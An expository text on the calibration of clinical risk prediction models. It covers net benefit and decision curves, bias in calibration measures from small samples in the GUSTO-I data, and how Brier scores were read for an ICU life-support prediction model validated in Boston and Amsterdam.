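A doctor who can treat only 100 people could choose the 100 with the highest predictions, and only the order of the predictions would matter. Using a treatment threshold requires the predicted risks themselves to be accurate, because the threshold comes from comparing the benefit of treatment with its harm, and the benefit depends on the person's actual risk.

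*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts heart attack risk by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose heart attack risk is above 10%, because it then prevents more than one heart attack per 100 people treated. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

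Suppose a model predicts 12% for someone whose true risk is 7%. The first drug would lower that person's risk of a heart attack by 0.7 percentage points and add a 1% risk of a serious side effect. The person would be better off without it, however well the model ranks patients.

### Deriving net benefit

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. For a person with risk p, the expected value of treatment is

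pB − (1 − p)H

At the decision threshold t, treating and not treating are equally good, so this value is zero. Rearranging gives

H / B = t / (1 − t)

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold. At 20% it is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the doctor accepts up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. In the drug example, someone who would have a heart attack gains 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 from treatment, and someone who would not loses 0.01. The ratio of loss to gain is 1/9, which is the odds at 10%.

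A model that selects people for treatment produces true positives (TP), who would have the event, and false positives (FP), who would not. The total value is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients n gives

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding 50 people per 1,000 who would have the event, with no unnecessary treatment. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0.

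For example, the 1,000 patients from the first section fall into three groups with true risks of 5%, 20% and 60%. Model A predicts these risks correctly, and model B predicts 10%, 40% and 90%. At a threshold of 40%, model A selects the 100 patients in the top group, of whom 60 have the event. Its net benefit is 60 − 40 × 2/3 = 33.3 per 1,000. Model B selects 400 patients, of whom 120 have the event, so its net benefit is 120 − 280 × 2/3 = −66.7 per 1,000.

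| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 50.0 | −62.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 42.9 | 0.0 | −214.3 | 0 |
| 40% | 33.3 | −66.7 | −416.7 | 0 |

The two models have the same AUC. At a treatment threshold of 20% they also lead to the same decisions, so model B's miscalibration does no harm there. At 10% model B is no better than treating everyone, and at 40% it is worse than treating no one.

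Miscalibration changes a decision only when a patient's predicted and true risks lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so how much it matters depends on the decision. Model B's miscalibration changes no decisions at the 20% threshold because the example has only three levels of risk. Real predictions take many values, so the threshold usually falls between some patients' predicted and true risks.

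A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006).

### When a model is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients in each of many scenarios, with a prevalence of 1%, 20% or 70%, to study how miscalibration affects net benefit. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

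- Overestimation could make a model harmful at thresholds above the prevalence, where it leads to too much treatment. Model B at 40% is an example.
- Underestimation could make a model harmful at thresholds below the prevalence, where it leaves out people who need treatment.
- Predictions that were too extreme could do harm on both sides.
- Predictions that were too moderate lowered net benefit but never made a model harmful.

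The damage was smaller when discrimination was better or when the threshold was near the prevalence.

For the same 1,000 patients, a model that underestimated risk by dividing every true risk by four would predict 1.25%, 5% and 15%. At a threshold of 8%, it would select only the top group for treatment, giving a net benefit of 56.5 per 1,000, compared with 76.1 for treating everyone.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in data from men with testicular cancer. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumor, but the operation doesn't help if the tissue is benign. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue had an AUC of 0.77 in 315 American patients, but a calibration slope of only 0.53. At thresholds up to 15%, it was worse than assuming every patient had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than assuming none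 did. After recalibration, the model was no longer worse than either assumption, but the researchers recalibrated and tested it on the same American patients.

The NICE Framingham equation was another of their examples of a harmful model, at thresholds of about 20% and higher. In Collins and Altman's decision curves, it had no net benefit at 20% in either sex. QRISK2's net benefit in men was higher by 5 per 1,000, equivalent to finding five more men who would have an event without treating any more unnecessarily. In women, QRISK2 gained only 2 per 1,000 over treating no one. The analysis allows for incomplete follow-up. Using the event counts from the table above in the net benefit formula would give the wrong answer, because most of them cover much less than ten years.

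### Moving the threshold instead of the model

If a model's predictions are too high, a doctor could use a higher threshold. Some researchers choose the threshold formally by stating how much worse a missed event is than an unnecessary treatment, then finding the threshold with the lowest expected cost in the validation data. Van Calster and colleagues report that this method moves ADNEX's threshold from 10% to 6%. Because the method uses only the order of the predictions, a model whose predictions are too high or too low by any amount can still lead to good decisions.

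For a single fixed decision, changing a model's threshold can compensate for a difference in calibration. Raising model B's threshold from 40% to 50% would make it select the same 100 patients as model A. In the British data, Framingham at 15% selects 322 men per 1,000, 36 of them with an event, and QRISK2 at 10% selects 309, 38 of them with an event. The same 5-point gap separates Framingham's 20% threshold from QRISK2's 15%, so a Framingham threshold of about 25% would probably have selected nearly the same number of men as QRISK2 at 20%.

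Shifting the threshold works less well for women. At a 10% threshold, Framingham selects 255 women per 1,000, of whom 23 have an event, while QRISK2 selects 194, of whom 22 do. Part of this gap comes from how the Framingham equation ranks women, which a new threshold cannot change. Framingham's error also varies with age, so any single threshold would correspond to different true risks in younger and older women.

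Thresholds also vary between patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that a patient with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Collins and Altman suggested that men and women may need different thresholds for heart disease, and a later cohort study, *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, examined thresholds that differ by age as well. A doctor using a miscalibrated model would need a corrected threshold for each case. A full list of these corrections would contain the same information as the calibration curve, and finding them would take the same local outcome data as recalibrating the model.

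Changing the treatment threshold does not correct the risk estimate a patient is given. In its current guideline, *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), NICE tells doctors to offer people information about their absolute risk and the absolute benefits and harms of treatment over ten years. Suppose a man has a true risk of 15% and the model predicts 20%. If a drug lowers risk by a quarter, his doctor would tell him to expect a reduction of 5 percentage points when the real one is 3.75. A higher threshold might correctly leave him untreated, but both figures he was given would still be wrong.

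### New equations and new thresholds

NICE withdrew its recommendation of the Framingham equation in 2010, two years before the large validation, and left doctors free to choose a model. In 2014 it lowered the risk threshold for a full assessment to 10%. Its 2025 quality standard, *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, also uses 10% as the threshold for prescribing a statin or another lipid-lowering drug. By the 2012 counts, QRISK2 would select 309 per 1,000 men and 194 per 1,000 women at 10%, compared with 110 and 48 at 20%. Framingham would select 494 per 1,000 men at 10%.

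The current British model is QRISK3. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle developed it with data from 7.89 million patients and tested it on 2.67 million from other practices in the same database (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). NICE has recommended it since 2023. One reason to prefer it is that QRISK2 leaves out several conditions, including migraine, lupus and severe mental illness, and may underestimate risk in people who have them. NICE also warns that any of these tools may underestimate risk in some groups, such as people who take HIV treatment or have recently stopped smoking.

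In the United States, the 2026 guideline changed both the risk model and the treatment threshold. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, it replaces the pooled cohort equations with new ones called PREVENT, which estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The guideline recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more and describes them as reasonable from 3%, after a discussion between doctor and patient.

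Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) puts PREVENT's risk estimates about 40% to 50% below those of the old equations. About as many adults qualify for a discussion of statins at a 3% threshold with PREVENT as at 5% with the old equations, as a simple conversion would suggest, since reducing 5% by 40% gives 3%. Individual patients' estimates change far more than the number of adults who qualify. Someone whose old estimate was 10% would now typically be told 5% to 6%.

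The guideline's 3% threshold is also based on prevention trials, in which the benefit of statins exceeded the potential harm in groups with a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. Those rates were observed, so the threshold suits a model only if about three in 100 people with a predicted risk of 3% have an event within ten years.

The 40% to 50% gap is between two sets of predictions, so it can't show by itself which set is right. HCPLive's *2026 dyslipidemia guidelines new risk tools explained by experts* describes the old equations as known to overestimate risk, which supports the change. But if the lower estimates fell below the observed event rate in some population, doctors would leave some people there untreated even though their true risk is above the threshold.

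## Heart attack trial data: how sample size distorts measures of calibration

Researchers have to check whether PREVENT or any other model gives correct risks by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of a limited number of patients. In a small sample, chance alone moves the calibration curve off the diagonal, which raises the ICI even if the model's risks are correct.

GUSTO-I, a trial of four clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, provides data for measuring this effect. The trial, published in 1993, had 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) randomly set aside 32,000 patients for validation and used the other 8,830 to develop models that predict death within 30 days. They fitted one logistic regression to all 8,830 patients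 and another to a random 500 of them, using the same seven predictors, including age, sex, diabetes and low blood pressure. The 500 patients included only about 35 deaths, or five per predictor, so overfitting was likely.

The researchers then tested both finished models on random samples of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 validation patients. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times, with a new random split each time.

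### ICI, E50, E90 and expected calibration error

The ICI is the average distance between the smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal. If pᵢ is patient i's predicted risk and g(pᵢ) is the height of the curve at that risk,

ICI = (1/n) Σ |g(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

E50 and E90 use the same distances. E50 is their median, and E90 is the distance that 90% of patients do not exceed. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is more common in machine learning, uses groups of patients instead of a smooth curve. With nₖ patients in group k, an observed event frequency of oₖ and an average prediction of Pₖ,

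ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |oₖ − Pₖ|

In the first section's example with 1,000 patients, model B's predictions were too high by 5 percentage points for 600 patients, by 20 points for 300 and by 30 points for 100. Its ICI is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12, and its ECE for the three groups is also 0.12. E50 is 0.05 and E90 is 0.20, so most patients have an error well below the average.

### The same model in samples of different sizes

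The table gives the average ICI over the 100 repeats, before and after a correction explained below.

| Validation patients | 8,830-patient model, raw | 8,830-patient model, corrected | 500-patient model, raw | 500-patient model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
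| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The model developed on 8,830 patients is well calibrated, with an ICI of 0.0044 in the largest sample. In samples of 500 the same model has an average ICI of 0.0130, almost a fifth of the average risk of death. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ICI of about 0.0120 in samples of that size.

With 32,000 validation patients, the ICI of the model developed on 500 patients is 3.6 times that of the better model. With 500 validation patients, it is only 1.5 times as high, so the two models look much more alike. The published standard errors also imply that the better model's ICI had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across validation samples of 500 patients, so a single study could easily report 0.005 or 0.020.

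### Why noise adds up

Suppose a model's true gap at some level of risk is zero, but the calibration curve comes out 2 points too high there in half of all validation studies and 2 points too low in the other half. The average estimated gap is zero, which is correct. But the average absolute gap is 2 points, because taking absolute values makes every error positive, so the errors no longer cancel.

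More generally, let e be the true gap at one level of risk and s the standard error of the curve at that point. If the estimated gap follows a normal distribution, its absolute value follows what statisticians call a folded normal distribution, with the mean

s √(2/π) exp(−e²/2s²) + |e| (2Φ(|e|/s) − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When e is zero, the second term disappears and the exponential equals 1, which leaves s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. A perfectly calibrated point therefore has an average measured gap of about 0.8 standard errors. The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows, to about 0.17s when the true gap equals one standard error and 0.02s when it equals two.

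Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical calibration curve. Where the true gap is 0.010, the average estimate is 0.025, which implies a standard error of about 0.03. There is almost no bias where the true gap is 0.045, since the average estimate is 0.047.

The standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, and so is the ICI that a perfectly calibrated model gets by chance. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated 1,000 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The average ICI was 0.020 with 461 patients and 0.014 with 922, although the true value was zero.

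The ECE has the same bias, which also depends on the number of groups. If 1,000 patients all have a true risk of about 20% and correct predictions, ten groups of 100 would give an ECE of about 0.03, while fifty groups of 20 would give about 0.07. The reliability part of the Brier score is also biased upward, but this bias is easier to correct. The expected value of a squared estimated gap is e² + s², so the analyst can subtract s².

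The bias hardly matters when the whole curve is far from the diagonal. ADNEX had an ICI of 9.4 percentage points in 894 women, and its predictions were on average 9 points too low. Random errors largely cancel in that average because positive and negative errors offset each other, so the small sample probably explains little of the ICI.

### Two ways to correct the bias

The plug-in method estimates the bias at each point and subtracts it. It treats the observed gap as the true one, calculates what the average absolute gap would be in repeated studies, and takes the difference as the bias. When the true gap is near zero, the observed gap is usually larger, and the method then underestimates the bias.

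The inversion method estimates the true gap as the value that would produce the observed gap on average. If the observed gap is smaller than 0.8s, no true gap would produce it on average, and the method returns zero.

In the example with a true gap of 0.010, suppose the observed gap equals its average of 0.025. The plug-in method estimates a bias of about 0.007 and returns 0.018, while inversion returns the true gap of 0.010.

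An analyst can apply either method to each point (local) or to the whole curve at once (global). Global inversion multiplies all the observed gaps by one factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that the expected average of the absolute gaps equals the raw ICI. In a dataset of 248 people that comes with R, the raw ICI was 0.055, and a perfectly calibrated model would have had 0.043. The factor was 0.68, and the corrected ICI was 0.038.

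Sadatsafavi and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with validation samples of 250 to 4,000 patients, where they knew the true ICI. These are the averages with loess smoothing.

| Method | ICI of perfectly calibrated models (true value 0) | Bias for miscalibrated models | Average distance from the true ICI for miscalibrated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0245 | 0.0087 | 0.0127 |
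| Local plug-in | 0.0180 | 0.0044 | 0.0112 |
| Global plug-in | 0.0139 | 0.0026 | 0.0112 |
| Local inversion | 0.0149 | 0.0030 | 0.0110 |
| Global inversion | 0.0083 | 0.0024 | 0.0124 |

Global inversion removed the most bias, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend it. It was also the only method that worked well for E90. In perfectly calibrated models, it reduced E90 from 0.046 to 0.015, while the other methods left it at 0.041 or more.

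When a model really was miscalibrated (last column), global inversion often corrected too much, so its estimates were hardly closer to the true value than the raw ICI. When the smoother was a generalized additive model instead, the estimates were about 10% further away than the raw ICI. There is no tested rule yet for deciding when to apply a correction.

Even the best correction leaves some bias, because a corrected ICI, like an uncorrected one, cannot be negative. In the GUSTO data, the better model's corrected ICI was 0.0067 in samples of 500, well above the 0.0039 in the largest sample. The corrections also assume that the smoother is unbiased, which is often untrue near the lowest and highest predicted risks.

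### Small subgroups look worse than they are

Researchers who check a model for fairness often compare its calibration between groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnicities. The groups usually differ in size, and the smaller one has a larger standard error and therefore a higher ICI.

Suppose a hospital tests the better GUSTO model in two random samples from the same population, one of 8,000 patients and one of 500. The average raw ICIs would be 0.0048 and 0.0130, so the model would falsely seem almost three times as badly calibrated in the smaller group. Global inversion would reduce the ICIs to 0.0033 and 0.0067. That removes more than half of the difference, but someone who didn't know that sample size was the cause could still mistake the rest for unfairness.

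Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, found this problem in a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Their Brazilian database had about 20 times as many cases from light-skinned people as from dark-skinned people. The network's discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but several calibration measures, including the ECE, were worse for dark-skinned people. When the researchers randomly reduced the light-skinned group to the size of the dark-skinned group, the calibration differences disappeared.

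That result alone is not conclusive, because a smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a million artificial cases whose true risks they knew. When predictions were well calibrated, the ECE rose as the test sample shrank, but when they were badly calibrated, the real error was much larger than the effect of sample size. Recalibrated models are therefore especially prone to false differences between groups. Measures that compare the Brier score or a similar score before and after recalibration changed little with sample size.

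There were too few dark-skinned patients to tell whether the network was equally well calibrated for both groups. Groups with few patients in the validation data often had few in the development data too, which makes real miscalibration more likely. A raw ICI reflects both real miscalibration and small-sample bias, so it can make calibration in a small group look worse than it is, and a reader who knows about the bias may wrongly dismiss a real error as noise. Reporting an O:E ratio or calibration intercept for each group, with its confidence interval, avoids much of this problem, because a small sample widens the interval but does not consistently shift the estimate in one direction.

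*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) adds that a measure used to compare groups should also change little with prevalence, which often differs between groups. Checking many subgroups takes far more data. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025), methods that guarantee calibration within subgroups typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of patients and cover only groups chosen in advance. A newer test by Feng and colleagues searches all the subgroups in the data and needs fewer patients.

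### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test and its p-value

Some researchers use a statistical test to decide whether a model is calibrated. For the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the analyst sorts patients by predicted risk into ten groups of equal size and compares the observed number of events, O, with the expected number, E, in each group. With n patients in a group and an average prediction of P, the statistic is

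Σ (O − E)² / (n P (1 − P))

When the model fits the data, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom. A value above about 15.5 gives a p-value below 0.05, which researchers read as evidence of a poor fit.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for one group whose true risk is 12%, and its other predictions are perfect. If the group has 100 patients, the model predicts 10 events and 12 happen, which adds 0.44 to the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic. If it has 10,000 patients, the model predicts 1,000 events and 1,200 happen, which adds 44. With the same 2-percentage-point error, the model easily passes the test in the small study and clearly fails it in the large one.

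Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, fitted a model to a well-known dataset of 188 births, 58 of them with low birth weight. The model left out two interactions between predictors that earlier researchers had found, but the Hosmer-Lemeshow test did not detect a problem in this small sample (p = 0.26).

Newer tests did no better. The GiViTI test, which fits a flexible curve to the outcomes and checks whether it differs from the diagonal, gave a p-value of 0.59. Spiegelhalter's test, which compares the Brier score with the score expected if all the predicted risks were correct, gave a p-value of 0.87. Only two of the ten reported tests gave a p-value below 0.05.

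A model that leaves out an interaction is not strongly calibrated, but it can be close to moderately calibrated, so some of these tests may have passed it correctly. Ebrahim and El-Kotory point to the loess curve, which wavered around the diagonal until they added the interactions. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a curve from 188 births would probably waver even for a perfect model.

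In their simulations, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test wrongly rejected correct models about 5% of the time in the milder settings, as it should, but it detected wrong models less often than several other tests. They recommend using at least two of the better tests together with a calibration curve. Their simulations tested models on the same data used to fit them, so the tests may rank differently in external validation.

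### A tiny p-value with an ICI of 0.02

The opposite problem appears in a study from outside medicine. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt a published model that predicts when computer hard drives will fail, using data on 17,904 drives. Survival models like this one, which predict the time until an event, have to deal with censoring, where follow-up ends before the event happens. Most of the drives were still working at the end of the data, so the researchers knew only that these drives had lasted at least that long.

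The model's C-index, the counterpart of the AUC for survival times, was 0.96. The researchers checked calibration with a test called D-Calibration, which uses the model's predicted probability that each drive would survive up to the moment it actually failed. In a calibrated model these probabilities are evenly spread, with 10% in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The test rejected calibration at p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶.

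The errors were small. No tenth was off by more than 2.8 percentage points, and the ICI was 0.018 at 12 months, 0.021 at 24 months and 0.025 at 36 months. The p-value is so extreme mainly because there were so many drives.

When events are rare, the ICI can be small even if the calibration error is important. At 12 months the model predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail, and 4.3% did, an O:E ratio of 1.37. If this were a heart-risk model with a treatment threshold of 3% to 5%, an error of that size could change many decisions. The same drives were used to fit the model, so its errors on new drives may be larger.

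### Confidence bands

A confidence band shows how uncertain a calibration curve is. At each level of risk, it usually extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the curve. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at that point. The chance that the band contains the whole true curve is lower, so the diagonal may fall outside the band somewhere even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

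Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

Summary measures need confidence intervals too, but software may omit them. In a survival example from the CalibrationCurves documentation, the O:E ratio is 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.17) and the slope is 1.07 (0.82 to 1.32). The same output gives an ICI of 0.028, an E50 of 0.040 and an E90 of 0.058 without intervals, so a reader can't tell how much of each value is noise.

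Analysts usually calculate a confidence interval for the ICI by bootstrapping, recalculating the ICI in many resampled copies of the data. But the ICI has the same upward bias in every copy, and the interval never includes zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest correcting the ICI in each copy, which would allow the interval to include zero. Nobody has yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value.

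A standard interval also treats the model as fixed, although a different development sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose including that uncertainty in the interval. In their case study, it made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score and 78% for the calibration slope. The standard interval is reasonable for a hospital that will use one particular model. The wider interval is more useful for judging how strong the evidence behind the model is and whether to collect more data for development or validation. In the GUSTO data, the ICIs of models developed on 500 patients had a standard deviation of about 0.008 even with 32,000 validation patients, because each repeat used a different 500 patients for development.

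### How many patients a validation study needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. For calibration curves, the usual rule became 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. Samples of 2,000 GUSTO patients contain about 140 deaths, above the minimum of 100, but the better model's average raw ICI in these samples was still 0.0071, compared with 0.0044 in the largest sample.

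The precision of an estimated calibration slope depends on the spread of predicted risks as well as the number of events. The slope reflects how outcomes change as predicted risk rises, so it is hard to estimate when all the predictions are similar. When Snell and colleagues simulated a very narrow range of predictions, the confidence interval for the slope was wider than 1 even with about 500 events.

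Riley and colleagues therefore replace the fixed rule with a calculation for each model. The researcher states the expected prevalence, AUC and distribution of predicted risks, and how narrow the confidence intervals should be. The calculation gives a sample size for each performance measure, and the study needs the largest of them.

One example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. A study of this model would need 347 patients to estimate the AUC and 423 for the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio. Estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide would take 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. A simulation then produced calibration curves for studies of different sizes, assuming that the model was perfectly calibrated.

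| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves at most levels of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

Going from 949 to 2,137 patients improves the curves only a little, so Riley and colleagues consider 949 a sensible target. They advise researchers to draw such simulated curves before starting a study and to make sure the spread is small near the decision threshold.

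A stricter precision target can greatly increase the number of patients needed. For the thrombosis model, Snell and colleagues calculated that estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.2 wide would require 2,430 patients, 531 of them with a clot, while estimating the AUC would require only 385 patients. In a population where clots were rarer, estimating the slope would require 3,156 patients.

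A study may need far fewer patients if its only purpose is to decide whether to use a model. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) bases the sample size on how much the extra data would improve that decision, as measured by net benefit. For a COVID-19 deterioration model, this required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely would. But a sample large enough for a decision at one risk threshold may be too small to check the risks that doctors quote to patients above or below that threshold.

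## Predicting vasopressor and ventilator need in Boston and Amsterdam

A large validation sample reduces the noise in a calibration measure, but it does not solve the problems that arise when the measure mixes calibration with other things or when the outcome depends on doctors' decisions. Both problems affect models that predict which intensive care unit (ICU) patients will need life support.

A vasopressor is a drug, such as norepinephrine or phenylephrine, that narrows the blood vessels to raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start one when fluids alone have not worked. An inotrope, such as dobutamine, makes the heart beat more strongly. A mechanical ventilator moves air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough, either through a tube in the windpipe (invasive ventilation) or through a mask (non-invasive ventilation).

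In *FIRST-ICU*, Aikodon, Olier and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that predicts seven of these treatments together: the two kinds of ventilation, dobutamine, and four drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained it on 23,926 ICU admissions of at least 24 hours from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 12,603 admissions from AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch database.

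### Hourly probabilities after a six-hour gap

FIRST-ICU takes 12 hours of a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. It skips the next six hours, which gives staff time to find a ventilator or call a specialist. For each hour from 19 to 24, it gives the probability that the patient will be receiving a vasopressor and the probability that the patient will be on a ventilator.

Dutch and American doctors use different drugs, so Aikodon and colleagues merged the seven treatments into three "needs" for the test in Amsterdam. They also retrained the model on Boston data with only the variables that both databases record, then applied it to the Amsterdam data without further changes. These are the results for the first predicted hour.

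| | AUC, Boston | AUC, Amsterdam | Brier score, Boston | Brier score, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressors | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| Ventilation | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Inotropes | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The AUCs stayed above 0.93, so the model still ranked Amsterdam patients well. All three Brier scores rose, which Aikodon and colleagues interpret as a loss of calibration. They recommend recalibrating the model locally before any hospital uses its probabilities with a decision threshold. The advice is sensible, but the Brier scores are weak evidence for it.

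### Reading a Brier score as a calibration score

Aikodon and colleagues describe a lower Brier score as better calibration and a score of 0 as perfect calibration, which is close to one of the mistakes on Hoessly's list. The Brier scores for the seven treatments in the Boston test set are also hard to compare because the treatments had very different prevalences.

The table compares the published Brier scores for the first predicted hour with those of a null model that predicts the prevalence for every patient. The last column is the scaled Brier score, the proportion by which FIRST-ICU's score is lower than the null model's.

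| | Prevalence | Brier score | Null Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 46.2% | 0.0258 | 0.2486 | 0.90 |
| Dobutamine | 0.9% | 0.0014 | 0.0089 | 0.84 |
| Dopamine | 0.7% | 0.0021 | 0.0070 | 0.70 |
| Epinephrine | 1.1% | 0.0034 | 0.0110 | 0.69 |
| Norepinephrine | 11.3% | 0.0324 | 0.1005 | 0.68 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 0.9% | 0.0034 | 0.0091 | 0.63 |
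| Phenylephrine | 6.2% | 0.0256 | 0.0581 | 0.56 |

The predictions for invasive ventilation and phenylephrine have almost the same Brier score, but those for ventilation are far better. Their score is 90% lower than the null model's, compared with 56% lower for phenylephrine. The dobutamine predictions have the lowest Brier score, largely because fewer than 1% of patients were receiving the drug.

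The paper's abstract reports Brier scores below 0.035 for every treatment. A null model, which predicts the prevalence for every patient, also scores below 0.035 when the prevalence is below about 3.6%. Four of the seven treatments are that rare, so for them a score below 0.035 doesn't show that the predictions are better than a null model's.

The scaled score removes much of the effect of prevalence, but it still mixes calibration with discrimination. Phenylephrine's 0.56 could come from correct probabilities that don't separate patients very well, or from wrong probabilities that separate them better. Only a calibration curve, or the intercept and slope, can show which.

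The expected calibration error (ECE) also needs comparing with the prevalence. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (Koebe, Saibel and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier database from the same Boston hospital to predict whether doctors would start a vasopressor or inotrope in the next 15 minutes. Its model had an ECE of 0.00009, about a thousandth of the ECE of the ovarian cancer model ADNEX. But doctors started one of these drugs after only 0.2% of the time windows tested, so the error was about 4% of the average risk. The model was still well calibrated on average, but far from a thousand times better than ADNEX.

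At the threshold that caught 80% of the starts, only 0.43% of the flagged windows were followed by one, even though the predictions were well calibrated on average.

### Why the Brier scores rose in Amsterdam

A Brier score can rise from one cohort to another because calibration gets worse, discrimination gets worse, or the prevalence moves closer to 50%. In Amsterdam the AUCs fell and doctors used most of these treatments more often, so all three could have contributed.

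Aikodon and colleagues give the share of admissions in which patients ever received each treatment, but not the hourly prevalence in Amsterdam, which is needed to calculate the scaled scores there. In Boston, for example, between 11% and 19% of patients were receiving a vasopressor in the first predicted hour, depending on how many were receiving two at once. If the figure was 15%, the Brier score of 0.058 would give a scaled score of 0.55.

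If 27% of Amsterdam patients were receiving a vasopressor, the higher Brier score of 0.090 would give almost the same scaled score, 0.54. That prevalence is plausible, since patients received norepinephrine in 57% of admissions in Amsterdam and 29% in Boston.

Higher prevalence could also explain almost all of the fivefold rise in the Brier score for inotropes. Doctors gave dobutamine in 2.0% of Boston admissions and 9.6% of Amsterdam ones. If the hourly prevalence rose in the same proportion, from 0.9% to 4.3%, the scaled Brier score would fall only from about 0.78 to 0.76. This estimate is rough, because the Boston Brier score of 0.002 is reported to only one significant digit. The paper is also inconsistent about whether dopamine counts as an inotrope, and Amsterdam doctors used dopamine often.

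Prevalence cannot explain why the Brier score for ventilation was worse in Amsterdam. About 47% of Boston patients were on a ventilator in the first predicted hour, which gives a null Brier score of 0.249 and a scaled score of about 0.88. The null score cannot exceed 0.25 at any prevalence, so the scaled score in Amsterdam was at most 0.82. The ventilation predictions were therefore worse in Amsterdam, but the Brier score cannot show how much of the loss was in calibration and how much was in ranking.

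### Overestimation or underestimation

Aikodon and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the calibration error in Amsterdam. They write in the results section that the calibration curves show systematic overestimation, but in the discussion they write that the same curves show systematic underestimation and connect this with the higher use of ventilation in Amsterdam. The figure's caption explains the diagonal line but doesn't give the direction of the error. The main text doesn't resolve the contradiction because it has no O:E ratio, calibration intercept or slope for either city.

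Whether the predictions are too high or too low matters to a hospital that wants to use the model. Staff will prepare ventilators and infusions for patients who never receive them if the predictions are too high, and will be unprepared for some patients who do receive them if the predictions are too low.

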